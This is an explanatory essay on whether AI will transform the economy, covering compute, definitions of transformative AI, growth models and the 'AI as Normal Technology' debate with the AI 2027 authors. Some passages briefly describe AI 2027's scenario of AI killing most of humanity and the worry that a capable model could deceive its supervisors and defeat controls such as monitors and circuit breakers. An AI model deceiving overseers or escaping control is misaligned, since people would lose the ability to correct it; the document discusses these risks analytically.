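Which effect matters more depends on the use. Restricting a country's access to chips may only delay it in building AI with a fixed level of ability, such as guiding a novice through making a dangerous substance. If reaching that level is enough to cause harm, regulators will eventually have to deal with many developers instead of a few. But in a contest between attackers and defenders of computer networks, a small lead may be decisive, and the side with more compute can keep it.

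Slower growth in spending would help developers with smaller budgets keep pace with the frontier. In Gundlach and colleagues' model, a developer with a thousandth of the frontier's budget stays about five years behind if neither budget grows. If frontier spending keeps growing 3.57-fold a year, that developer falls almost a year further behind every year. But smaller developers also rely on methods that richer companies discover, so if a shortage of compute slowed those discoveries, the smaller developers would progress more slowly too.

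## What "transformative" means, and the argument that AI will be

Forecasts of compute can help predict what AI will be able to do, but people who agree about its future abilities may still disagree about how much AI will matter. Some call it a product and others a transformative technology.

### Products and general-purpose technologies

A technology can be a product, something that a company supplies to customers for money, and still be transformative. From the 1770s, Matthew Boulton and James Watt supplied steam engines to mine owners and charged them a share of their savings on coal. Steam power later became one of the main technologies of the industrial revolution. People who say that AI is just a product usually mean something stronger, that it is a tool which does part of a job while a person directs and checks it.

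The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave general-purpose technologies three marks in 1995:

- People use them across much of the economy.
- They keep improving for a long time.
- They prompt further inventions in the industries that use them.

The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) uses much the same criteria, and its examples include steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet. A general purpose technology may do little for productivity at first, because other industries need time to invent things that depend on it.

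### Definitions of transformative AI

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In rough terms, it is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky knew that this left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. AI counts as transformative if it meets any of these conditions:

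- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that then drives a transition on that scale.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, without help and for about what people would cost.
- It drives such a transition directly, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The condition about jobs concerns what AI can do, so a system could meet it before most employers had started using AI. The economy might then look ordinary for some time after transformative AI arrived. Karnofsky accepted that neither definition strictly implies the other.

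Many readers took "transformative AI" to mean something much smaller than Open Philanthropy intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far more modest change. He charted six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the original industrial revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death, the two world wars or the later "industrial revolutions" associated with electricity and computers.

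*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) also uses "transformative" for smaller changes, but divides the term into levels. Change at every level must be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it even with the necessary knowledge and resources.

| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One area of society, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
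| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The long-run measures of human progress and welfare | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Karnofsky's transformative AI corresponds to the radical level in this table. Someone who calls AI "transformative like electricity" is making a very different prediction from someone who calls it "transformative like the industrial revolution."

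Economists often use growth rates instead. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak within a year. Measuring from the previous peak excludes recoveries from disasters. At 30% a year, output doubles about every 2.6 years, compared with 23 years at 3%. This definition is easier to check than a comparison with history, but more demanding. Britain's industrial revolution took about a century and never came close to 30% annual growth, so AI could match its overall effects without causing explosive growth.

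### Testing the definitions

| Technology | Product? | General-purpose technology? | Transformative in Karnofsky's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| Internet | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI that settles open problems in mathematics while offices change little | Yes | Not yet | Not yet |

Offices everywhere use spreadsheets, and the software has kept improving. But few later inventions depend on the spreadsheet itself, so it is better to treat it as an application of the computer, which is a general-purpose technology. Electricity and the internet clearly have all three marks, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place electricity below the industrial revolution because it did not by itself change human welfare as sharply. They doubt that any single technology has. Steam power is the best candidate, but historians disagree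 about how much of the industrial revolution was due to it.

The mathematical AI is harder to classify. It might be narrowly transformative if it permanently changed how mathematicians work. It would not yet meet Karnofsky's condition about science, because the research must lead to a technology that drives a much wider transition. It would also fail his condition about jobs, since mathematicians earn a tiny share of the world's wages. Although impressive results in mathematics do not themselves transform the economy, they are evidence about what AI may soon be able to do.

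### The argument for transformation

The economic argument that AI will be transformative, in the stronger sense, has four premises:

1. AI will do most cognitive work.
2. Companies will be able to copy AI labour and expand it by spending money, as they do with machines.
3. More research labour will produce more ideas, and more ideas will raise growth.
4. No remaining bottleneck will hold the process back.

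If all four are true, growth should accelerate at least as dramatically as it did after the industrial revolution. Erdil and Besiroglu explain that labour is central to the argument because a business can reinvest its profits in more machines, but an economy can't turn its output into more adult workers in the same way. If AI could replace workers, spending more money could increase the supply of labour, the most important input to production.

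The best-known fast version of this story is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research, creating a feedback loop that makes them far more capable than people. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), AI agents outperform humans at virtually every task within two years, and the United States and China enter an arms race. Readers can choose between two endings. In the one where developers ignore warnings, AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons in mid-2030.

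By late 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast back to around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. A delay of a few years matters for anyone trying to prepare, but it makes little difference to the economic argument, because Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether explosive growth will happen this century. Their argument could hold even if AI 2027 turned out to be decades too early.

### Whether AI will do most cognitive work

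Some people in the industry expect AI to take over at least its own development soon. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put a 60% chance on AI being able to improve itself by 2028. The article also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who objects that AI still can't work without supervision. He says AI cannot do any job that existed in 2022, including translation and customer support, from start to finish.

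Chollet's objection is weaker than it sounds, because AI could do most cognitive work, measured in hours, without being able to do any whole job. Suppose a translator spends eight hours drafting for every two hours checking the draft and talking to clients. AI that did only the drafting would do 80% of the translator's work. The need for supervision still matters, mainly because the remaining two hours could limit how much the translator produces.

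The premise also covers only cognitive work. Erdil and Besiroglu's models require AI that can replace people in most or all economic tasks, and many of those tasks are physical. They consider it plausible that general-purpose robots will take much longer to develop than software, which would spread the gains over decades.

### Whether money can buy more AI workers

Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but running each copy takes chips and electricity. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how cheap this would have to be for explosive growth, under the cautious assumption that technology never improves. In their model, output is

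Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3,

where L is the number of workers, human or artificial, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and A is constant. The economy saves a share *s* of its output each year and spends it on more AI workers and more capital. Using US figures, they find that growth exceeds 30% a year if one AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7).

They then assume that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain. At a best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 2023 prices, the hardware for one worker would cost about $15,000. An economy that saved 20% of its output, which is common, would only just reach explosive growth. Some estimates for the brain are ten times higher, in which case an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. If hardware prices kept halving every two and a half years, the cost would fall back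 to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

The calculation leaves out robot bodies, and real AI systems may need much more or much less computation than a brain. The calculation also assumes that companies can buy as many chips as they want at today's price. By the end of 2025, the world had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. At the speed Erdil and Besiroglu assume for an H100, these could run about 32 million AI workers that each need as much computation as a brain, equal to around 1% of the world's workforce. If the stock of chips kept tripling every year, it could run 2.6 billion such workers four years later. If growth slowed, as the limits on money and electricity suggest it may, AI labour would be scarce even though it is easy to copy in principle.

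Another objection is that more workers do not automatically make people richer. When a population doubles and builds twice as many houses and factories, total output doubles but income per person stays the same. AI workers don't need houses, so people could have all the extra output, but they may not want that much more of the same goods. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that living standards could rise a lot even without new technology. In most countries, output would have to grow many times over for everyone to live as well as the richest residents do.

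### Whether more research means faster growth

The economist Benjamin Jones, in *AI in Research & Development*, argues that the effect of AI on research could become its most important economic effect, because it could change the rate of growth itself. Erdil and Besiroglu show how with a second model:

output = A × K^β

Here K is everything that money can buy, including AI workers, and β describes how much output rises with K. If doubling every input doubles output, β is 1. A is the level of technology, which rises with research, though ideas get harder to find. A common estimate for the United States implies that doubling research effort eventually multiplies A by 2^0.32, or about 1.25.

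If the economy doubles both K and its research effort, then with β = 1, output rises by a factor of 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. The economy has more than twice as much to reinvest, so the next doubling takes less time, and growth accelerates. This happens whenever β + 0.32 is greater than 1, that is, when β is above 0.68. Today's economy doesn't meet this condition because investment can add machines but not people, and the usual exponent for machines alone is about 0.3, which gives a total of only 0.62.

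If research becomes harder faster than this estimate implies, the acceleration may never start. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, compare research to fishing in a pond, where AI may be better at catching fish but can't add more. They also suggest that AI could make research easier in one way, by absorbing far more of the existing knowledge that human scientists spend more and more years learning. Experiments may still limit progress, just as a shortage of compute may limit AI research.

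History also gives reasons for doubt. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises the published version of his essay, many inventions of that period automated parts of research as well as production. Electricity, antibiotics and computers transformed people's lives, but none of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate.

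Erdil and Besiroglu respond that no earlier technology let an economy buy more labour of every kind. This is a good reply if AI can do nearly everything people do, but a much weaker one if AI automates only part of the economy, because earlier technologies did that too.

### Whether the remaining work is a bottleneck

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of their disagreement to "weak links", the parts of production that hold back everything else. The O-ring theory, an early version of the idea, is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Aghion and colleagues apply the idea to automation, arguing that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

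Suppose an engineering firm needs 80 hours of calculations and drawings and 20 hours of site visits for each project. If AI did the calculations and drawings instantly and for free, and the engineers could spend all their time on site visits, the firm could complete at most five projects in the time that one used to take, because each would still need 20 hours of visits. In the same way, if AI did the tasks that take up 80% of all working time, and the remaining tasks took as long as before, output would rise at most fivefold.

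The fivefold limit assumes that the tasks have to be done in fixed proportions. If better calculations could replace some of the site visits, the firm could complete more projects. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula allows for this:

increase in output = f^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here *f* is the share of tasks that people still have to do, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Fixed proportions correspond to σ = 0.

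| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 20% | 5 times | 11 times | 25 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 89 times | 400 times |

A fivefold rise in output would be enormous by historical standards, but it would be a one-time gain, not a permanently higher growth rate. It would count as explosive growth only if it happened within about six years. A hundredfold rise could take up to about 17 years and still count.

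The table assumes that automated work becomes unlimited, which the supply of chips would prevent for a long time, and that everyone whose work AI takes over can move to the work that remains. Both assumptions raise the table's estimates. Charles Jones gives a much lower illustrative figure, a 19% rise in GDP if AI replaced all cognitive labour and so supplied half of the economy's inputs. A formula of this type gives 19% if σ is about 0.2 and nobody moves to other work. If everyone could move, output would rise to about 2.4 times its original level with the same σ. The lower figure is more realistic for the first few years, since an accountant can't quickly become an electrician, but it is probably too low for the long run.

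Nobody has measured σ well enough to settle the matter. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for how easily capital can replace labour in the United States. But Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, point out that these estimates differ from the elasticity between tasks because they also reflect companies automating more tasks when wages are high. This makes capital and labour look more interchangeable, so the elasticity between tasks is probably lower than these estimates.

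### Whether the unautomated share keeps shrinking

One reply is that the share of work left to people can shrink. If AI does 80% of tasks today, it may do 90% in a few years and 99% later. Past growth supports this to some extent. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stopped expanding in 1950, US businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between then and 2023, even with the same improvements in machines. Most of the benefit of automation came from using machines for more tasks.

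Whether growth explodes depends on how the share of tasks still done by humans shrinks. Suppose AI takes over one percentage point of tasks every year, and tasks have to be done in fixed proportions. Cutting the human share from 100% to 99% raises output by only 1%, but cutting it from 2% to 1% doubles output. Growth would look ordinary for decades, then become explosive as the last tasks were automated. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this a strong reason to expect explosive growth if full automation is possible.

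But automation could get harder as it progresses. Aghion and colleagues describe an economy that automates a constant percentage of the *remaining* tasks each year. Growth then stays steady, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income in the long run, even as their share of the tasks shrinks toward zero. For this kind of automation alone to produce 30% growth, the share of tasks left to people would have to fall by about 23% every year at σ = 0, or 12% at σ = 0.5. If a few essential tasks could never be automated, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at them.

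Jones and Tonetti use the history of US automation to estimate how AI might affect economic growth. If AI continues the broad pattern of the past, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, their model predicts infinite income by around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, but the result shows that weak links delay explosive growth in their model without always preventing it.

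These numbers are not very secure. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks each industry had automated and when, a step they describe as heroic. In their January 2026 draft, growth reached at least 5% a year in every scenario, twice the March figure for 2075, though the January simulations ran for longer.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that even Jones's fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, assumes slow automation. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, believing that AI will be general enough to remove weak links sooner. The two sides could agree on the equations and still disagree about the speed of automation, because past automation is a poor guide if AI can learn new tasks without people designing a new machine for each one. If every industry needs its own years of adaptation, which is closer to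 Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology, the past is a much better guide.

### Limits that intelligence may not remove

Some bottlenecks could remain even if AI could do every human task. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants, which are subject to the laws of thermodynamics, have become only modestly more efficient. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such limits exist but think they are far away. People have built on only about 1.5% of the world's habitable land and use about a thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the ground. That would allow output to grow roughly a hundredfold even if people never used land more efficiently.

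How fast companies could build is a more serious constraint. China's economy has grown by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in its best years. Explosive growth would require the world economy to grow twice as fast as China's did at its peak. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is plausible if AI helps build, but no large economy has grown that fast.

Governments could also require human involvement by law, for example in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last, because the gains from removing them would be so large. They cite Britain's attempt between the 1780s and the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country, which smugglers defeated. The comparison isn't very close, because Britain was trying to keep its technology from foreigners, whereas a rule that a doctor must approve each prescription applies to hospitals that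 a government already inspects.

After weighing the objections, Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do nearly all human work. They say a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the same odds to widespread automation and explosive growth both happening. The two estimates are consistent only if widespread automation is almost certain, which the paper doesn't try to prove. A reader who accepted their economics but gave widespread automation a 50% chance would put the probability of explosive growth at about 25%.

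AI could still be dangerous if economic growth stayed slow. Charles Jones argues that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, because producing something valuable requires every essential step to work, while an attacker has to break only one. An AI system that was superhuman at programming and ordinary at everything else might add little to economic growth, yet help someone disable the financial system. So AI could change history through the damage it does long before it transforms the economy.

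## The argument that AI is an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a professor and a doctoral student in computer science at Princeton, expect AI to change the economy as profoundly as electricity did, and about as slowly. They make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. While Erdil and Besiroglu asked what would happen to growth if AI could do nearly all human work, Narayanan and Kapoor ask how AI abilities developed in the laboratory come to change people's work, which they think will take decades.

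"AI as Normal Technology" describes today's AI as a tool, not a humanlike agent, and predicts that it will remain a tool for the foreseeable future. The paper also argues that people should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough.

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. They expect AI to eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as machines did with physical ones, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement they wrote in November 2025 with people who wrote the AI 2027 scenario. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, objects that "normal" is the wrong word for a change that large. The objection to the label is fair, but the two camps disagree much more about speed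 and control than about whether AI will matter.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) restates Narayanan and Kapoor's core thesis that a long causal chain runs from a more capable model to its effects on society, and that both benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. People can therefore intervene at many points. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a very weak claim, and few of their critics reject it. The claims that could turn out false are that this process takes decades and that people stay in control throughout.

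### From a method to a changed economy

The essay separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from diffusion, the spread of those products into use. Narayanan, in slides for a World Bank conference, splits diffusion in two and gives an example, a measure and some speed limits for each stage:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
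| Product development | AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Unreliable models, the last steps to a usable product |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the product, safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A sudden advance in methods does not necessarily cause a sudden change in the economy, because the later stages still take time. The essay's main example is self-driving cars. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, since losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets a car drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But a crash can kill someone, so developers could expand testing only a little each round, and the process took over two decades.

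Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar loops in many industries. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it on the job, one organisation at a time. Testing whether a drug or an economic policy works also requires experiments on people, and societies won't let developers run as many of these as they like.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. If self-driving took two decades because AI needs far more experience than a person, the delay could shrink as AI needs less data to learn. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the related possibility that an AI with superhuman programming ability would pick up general skills and then need little feedback to master other work.

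Faster learning would shorten the loop, but companies would still have to prove that the product was safe. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show from that record alone, with 95% confidence, that it was no more dangerous. A better learning algorithm wouldn't provide this evidence, though companies could gather it faster by running more cars or by also looking at minor crashes.

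Another part of the premise has become less accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that Sutton's Bitter Lesson does not apply to products, because a social media recommendation system still needs perhaps a million lines of hand-written code around the learned model. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique posted on LessWrong, responds that AI now writes much of this kind of code, including about 90% of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Developers still have to work out what customers need and whether the product is dependable, but writing the code no longer slows them down much.

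### What electrification required

The essay's historical model for the last stage is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David analysed in 1990. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Owners first replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, according to a history by the software company Cutover. This arrangement, which engineers called group drive, brought little gain in efficiency.

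The gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so owners could spread them across a single storey in the order of the work. This required different buildings and new ways of controlling production. Workers had more autonomy, which changed how owners hired and trained them. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so companies had to experiment.

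Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but the benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years. Electricity did not supply 75% of manufacturing power until 1929.

Electrification is an imperfect comparison for AI. To electrify, a factory owner had to replace buildings and equipment that might have lasted for decades, while a company can give all its employees a new AI model on the day it comes out. An AI system can also help a company reorganize, which an electric motor couldn't do. It can write the software that connects it to the company's records, draft new procedures and teach the staff to use them. AI could therefore speed up its own diffusion, and better AI could speed it up more.

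Narayanan and Kapoor accept that deployment is now almost instant, but they argue in their guide that this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because having access to a tool is different from using it well. They explain that adoption feels faster than it is because people now have to decide about each new use of AI as soon as they hear of it, whereas early internet users had years to get used to the idea while prices fell. Even Sam Altman, who has products to sell as the head of OpenAI, has said that adoption feels "surprisingly slow" (The Irish Times, *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?*, 2026).

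The guide also points to obstacles that good advice can't remove. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks, and modernising such institutions takes reform and collective agreement. This argument is convincing for public services and monopolies, but in a competitive industry, a new company can organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from older firms. The slowest organisations may therefore not determine how quickly the industry changes. The history of electrification is better evidence of what reorganisation involves than of how long it will take with AI.

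The LessWrong critic concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in expecting the labour market to be recognisable in 2035, but argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. Earlier inventions gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, while AI can increasingly do the thinking as well. If so, the history of electricity may be a better guide to AI's early decades than to its long-term effects.

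### High-stakes work and the keenest adopters

AI should spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier work, Narayanan, Kapoor and others listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as their risk of committing a crime or mistreating a child. Most of these systems used simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used transformers. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal.

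Their example is a tool from the medical-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its training inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly detecting the doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the tool did no better than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before patients had received tests or treatment.

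But this case also counts against the premise, because many hospitals didn't go slowly even though the danger gave them good reason to. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, US hospitals adopted the tool widely, and later evaluations found it much less accurate than Epic had advertised.

The AI Futures Project argues that the keenest adopters, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needed meetings, contracts and training to install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what is missing. The two sides disagree about how common this is. They cite surveys in which 76% and about 12% of doctors used chatbots for clinical decisions or second opinions, though the surveys presumably asked different questions.

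Self-driving cars provide a better answer to this objection. Cruise and Uber were less careful than their rival Waymo, and both left the business, Cruise after regulators revoked its licence. Keen adopters can set the pace only if they survive their mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media turned out differently, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Much of the advice people get from AI is more like social media than driving in this respect. For example, a doctor who acts on a chatbot's bad suggestion may never find out that it was bad.

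A more serious objection is that AI's developers can use it before the rest of society does. The AI Futures Project's argument rests mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation of how they use their own models, and their staff are unusually good at using them. If AI speeds up their research, capabilities could advance a long way while hospitals and law firms are still deciding which AI products to buy.

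Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own technical design. This is a good answer where the benefits depend on customers, but a weaker one where the concern is harm, because a company or an army with a far more capable system could do damage without waiting for others to adopt it. Their original essay explicitly leaves military AI out of its analysis.

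The guide also said the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. This makes the guide's claim look overconfident, although a doubled pace is far from runaway self-improvement.

### Why test scores mislead

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to score, the less likely it is to resemble professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't to answer exam questions. A computer can check whether a model has sorted legal requests into the right categories. Writing a court filing is harder to score because good lawyers can disagree about the best strategy, and automating that work would change the profession far more.

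Forecasts can have the same weakness. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters put the chance of reaching it by 2040 at 95%, but this forecast is weak evidence about whether AI will replace professionals. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer trials that measure how much a tool helps professionals with realistic work. In early 2025, they found that such trials generally showed modest benefits, mostly from helping people rather than replacing them.

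An average score also doesn't show how predictable a system is. Suppose two AI agents each complete 90% of their tasks. One always fails at the same kind of task, which a manager can assign to a person instead. The other fails at random, so someone has to check all of its work. In a paper described by Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

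In May 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied similar scrutiny to Google's claims about what its agents had built with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google had launched that week.

High scores may also have less effect on a job than forecasters expect. In 2016, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Thompson noted in May 2026 that radiologists' employment and wages were still rising. Narayanan doubts that the reason is any particular skill at which radiologists still beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If that's right, economic models that add up automated tasks will overestimate how quickly AI replaces workers.

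Critics of this argument can point to achievements that are very different from passing an exam. For example, *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, which it couldn't have done by recalling the answer. The result is still consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because mathematicians can check a proof much more easily than lawyers can judge a strategy.

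It fits less well with the common-ground statement's prediction that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, this prediction proved wrong within a year. The AI 2027 team had also agreed to it, so it was not peculiar to the normal-technology view.

### Who stays in control

As AI takes over tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their working time telling it what to do and checking the results. They compare this to the industrial revolution. Most jobs were once manual labour, but many factory workers now monitor machines, control quality and respond to breakdowns.

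They don't want a person to approve every action an AI system takes. The person would become a rubber stamp, or the company would lose business to less careful competitors. They suggest methods from other kinds of engineering:

- Auditors test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitoring software alerts a person when the system behaves unexpectedly.
- Circuit breakers stop the system when it crosses a safety limit.
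- The system has access only to the data and tools that its task requires.
- Designers make its actions reversible where possible.

They expect market forces to encourage such controls, because AI that makes too many errors is bad for business, though they also want regulation.

This argument assumes that AI won't become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual because fast calculation matters so much. They argue that in many other fields, people already perform about as well as the randomness of the world allows. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

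The LessWrong critic thinks chess will prove typical. After world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he argued that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013, the person added nothing. Comparing AI with "people acting with the help of AI" hides this kind of change, because anyone who repeats the AI's answer does as well as the AI. The comparison should test whether adding a person improves on the AI's result alone.

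Speed also doesn't explain every case in which machines outperform people. The critic notes that people's accuracy at predicting protein structures levelled off at about 40%, while DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%.

Neither prediction has been settled yet. The critic cites the Forecasting Research Institute's findings that language models have overtaken the median member of the public and are about 20% behind superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. If recent trends continue, the models will match superforecasters by mid-2027. That would not by itself refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not clearly beat trained people, especially teams using simple software.

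On persuasion, the critic cites an experiment in which GPT-4 won most debates against people when it had personal information about them. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and the prediction is about persuading people to act in ways that harm them.

The AI Futures Project agrees that ordinary controls will help while AI is close to human level. It compares using them on more capable AI to using good passwords against a foreign intelligence service. Intelligence agencies use computer security but also try to make sure their own employees are loyal. The equivalent for AI is alignment, which means training systems to act as people intend.

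In their joint statement, both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved and that current AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems. Narayanan and Kapoor regard alignment as one safeguard among several, while AI 2027 expects the other safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

The premise that people can keep AI under control depends more than the others on how capable AI becomes. Institutions could adopt AI slowly even if models improved quickly, but people and weaker AI systems might not be able to supervise a model that could deceive them.

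The same uncertainty affects the policy advice in *AI as Normal Technology*. The paper recommends resilience, meaning preparations that limit the damage when something goes wrong, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. It opposes most attempts to restrict who can obtain powerful AI, arguing that such restrictions concentrate power and create single points of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the openly available models they favour could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they call for caution with such measures and readiness to change course.

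### What would count against the thesis

By the authors' own account, news about a single model should hardly matter. Interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, which they found strange. Their guide explains that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind. They have named other observations that would count against them:

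- Developers build and deploy "strong AGI" within about ten years of the 2025 statement. This means AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.
- AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The guide says that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong in that case.
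- AI clearly outperforms trained people at forecasting or at harmful persuasion.
- A general-purpose personal assistant works without special setup in 2025 or 2026. Narayanan said this would significantly change his view, according to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*.

The deadline for the assistant has almost arrived, but whether it is met depends on how reliable the assistant has to be. According to the joint statement, none of its authors would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. An assistant that books nine out of ten flights correctly is impressive, but few people would let it use their credit card unsupervised.

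The test of strong AGI will take much longer to settle. When they signed the statement, the three AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Before it is developed, both sides expect AI to behave much like a normal technology, with industries gradually handing tasks to AI and people moving to the work that remains. Participants in a two-day workshop in July 2025 looked for strong disagreements about the near term and found none. An economy that still looks ordinary in 2028 would therefore be weak evidence for either side.

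Narayanan and Kapoor call the adoption rate of new AI applications a key metric to track. As of April 2025, they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where regulation didn't prevent it. If organisations quickly began handing such tasks to AI, and people checked less and less of the work, that would seriously weaken the thesis well before anyone agreed that strong AGI had arrived.

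## How much oversight AI work still needs

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will move into directing and checking AI as it takes over their tasks. This oversight could become a large part of most jobs or a brief formality, depending on how often AI fails and how hard the failures are to notice. The hardest task a model can do is a poor guide to either.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is how difficult a task a system can complete, and reliability is how consistently it completes tasks of a given kind. A system that is capable of every step in a 100-step job, but gets each step right 99% of the time, completes about 37% of such jobs if any error ruins the job.

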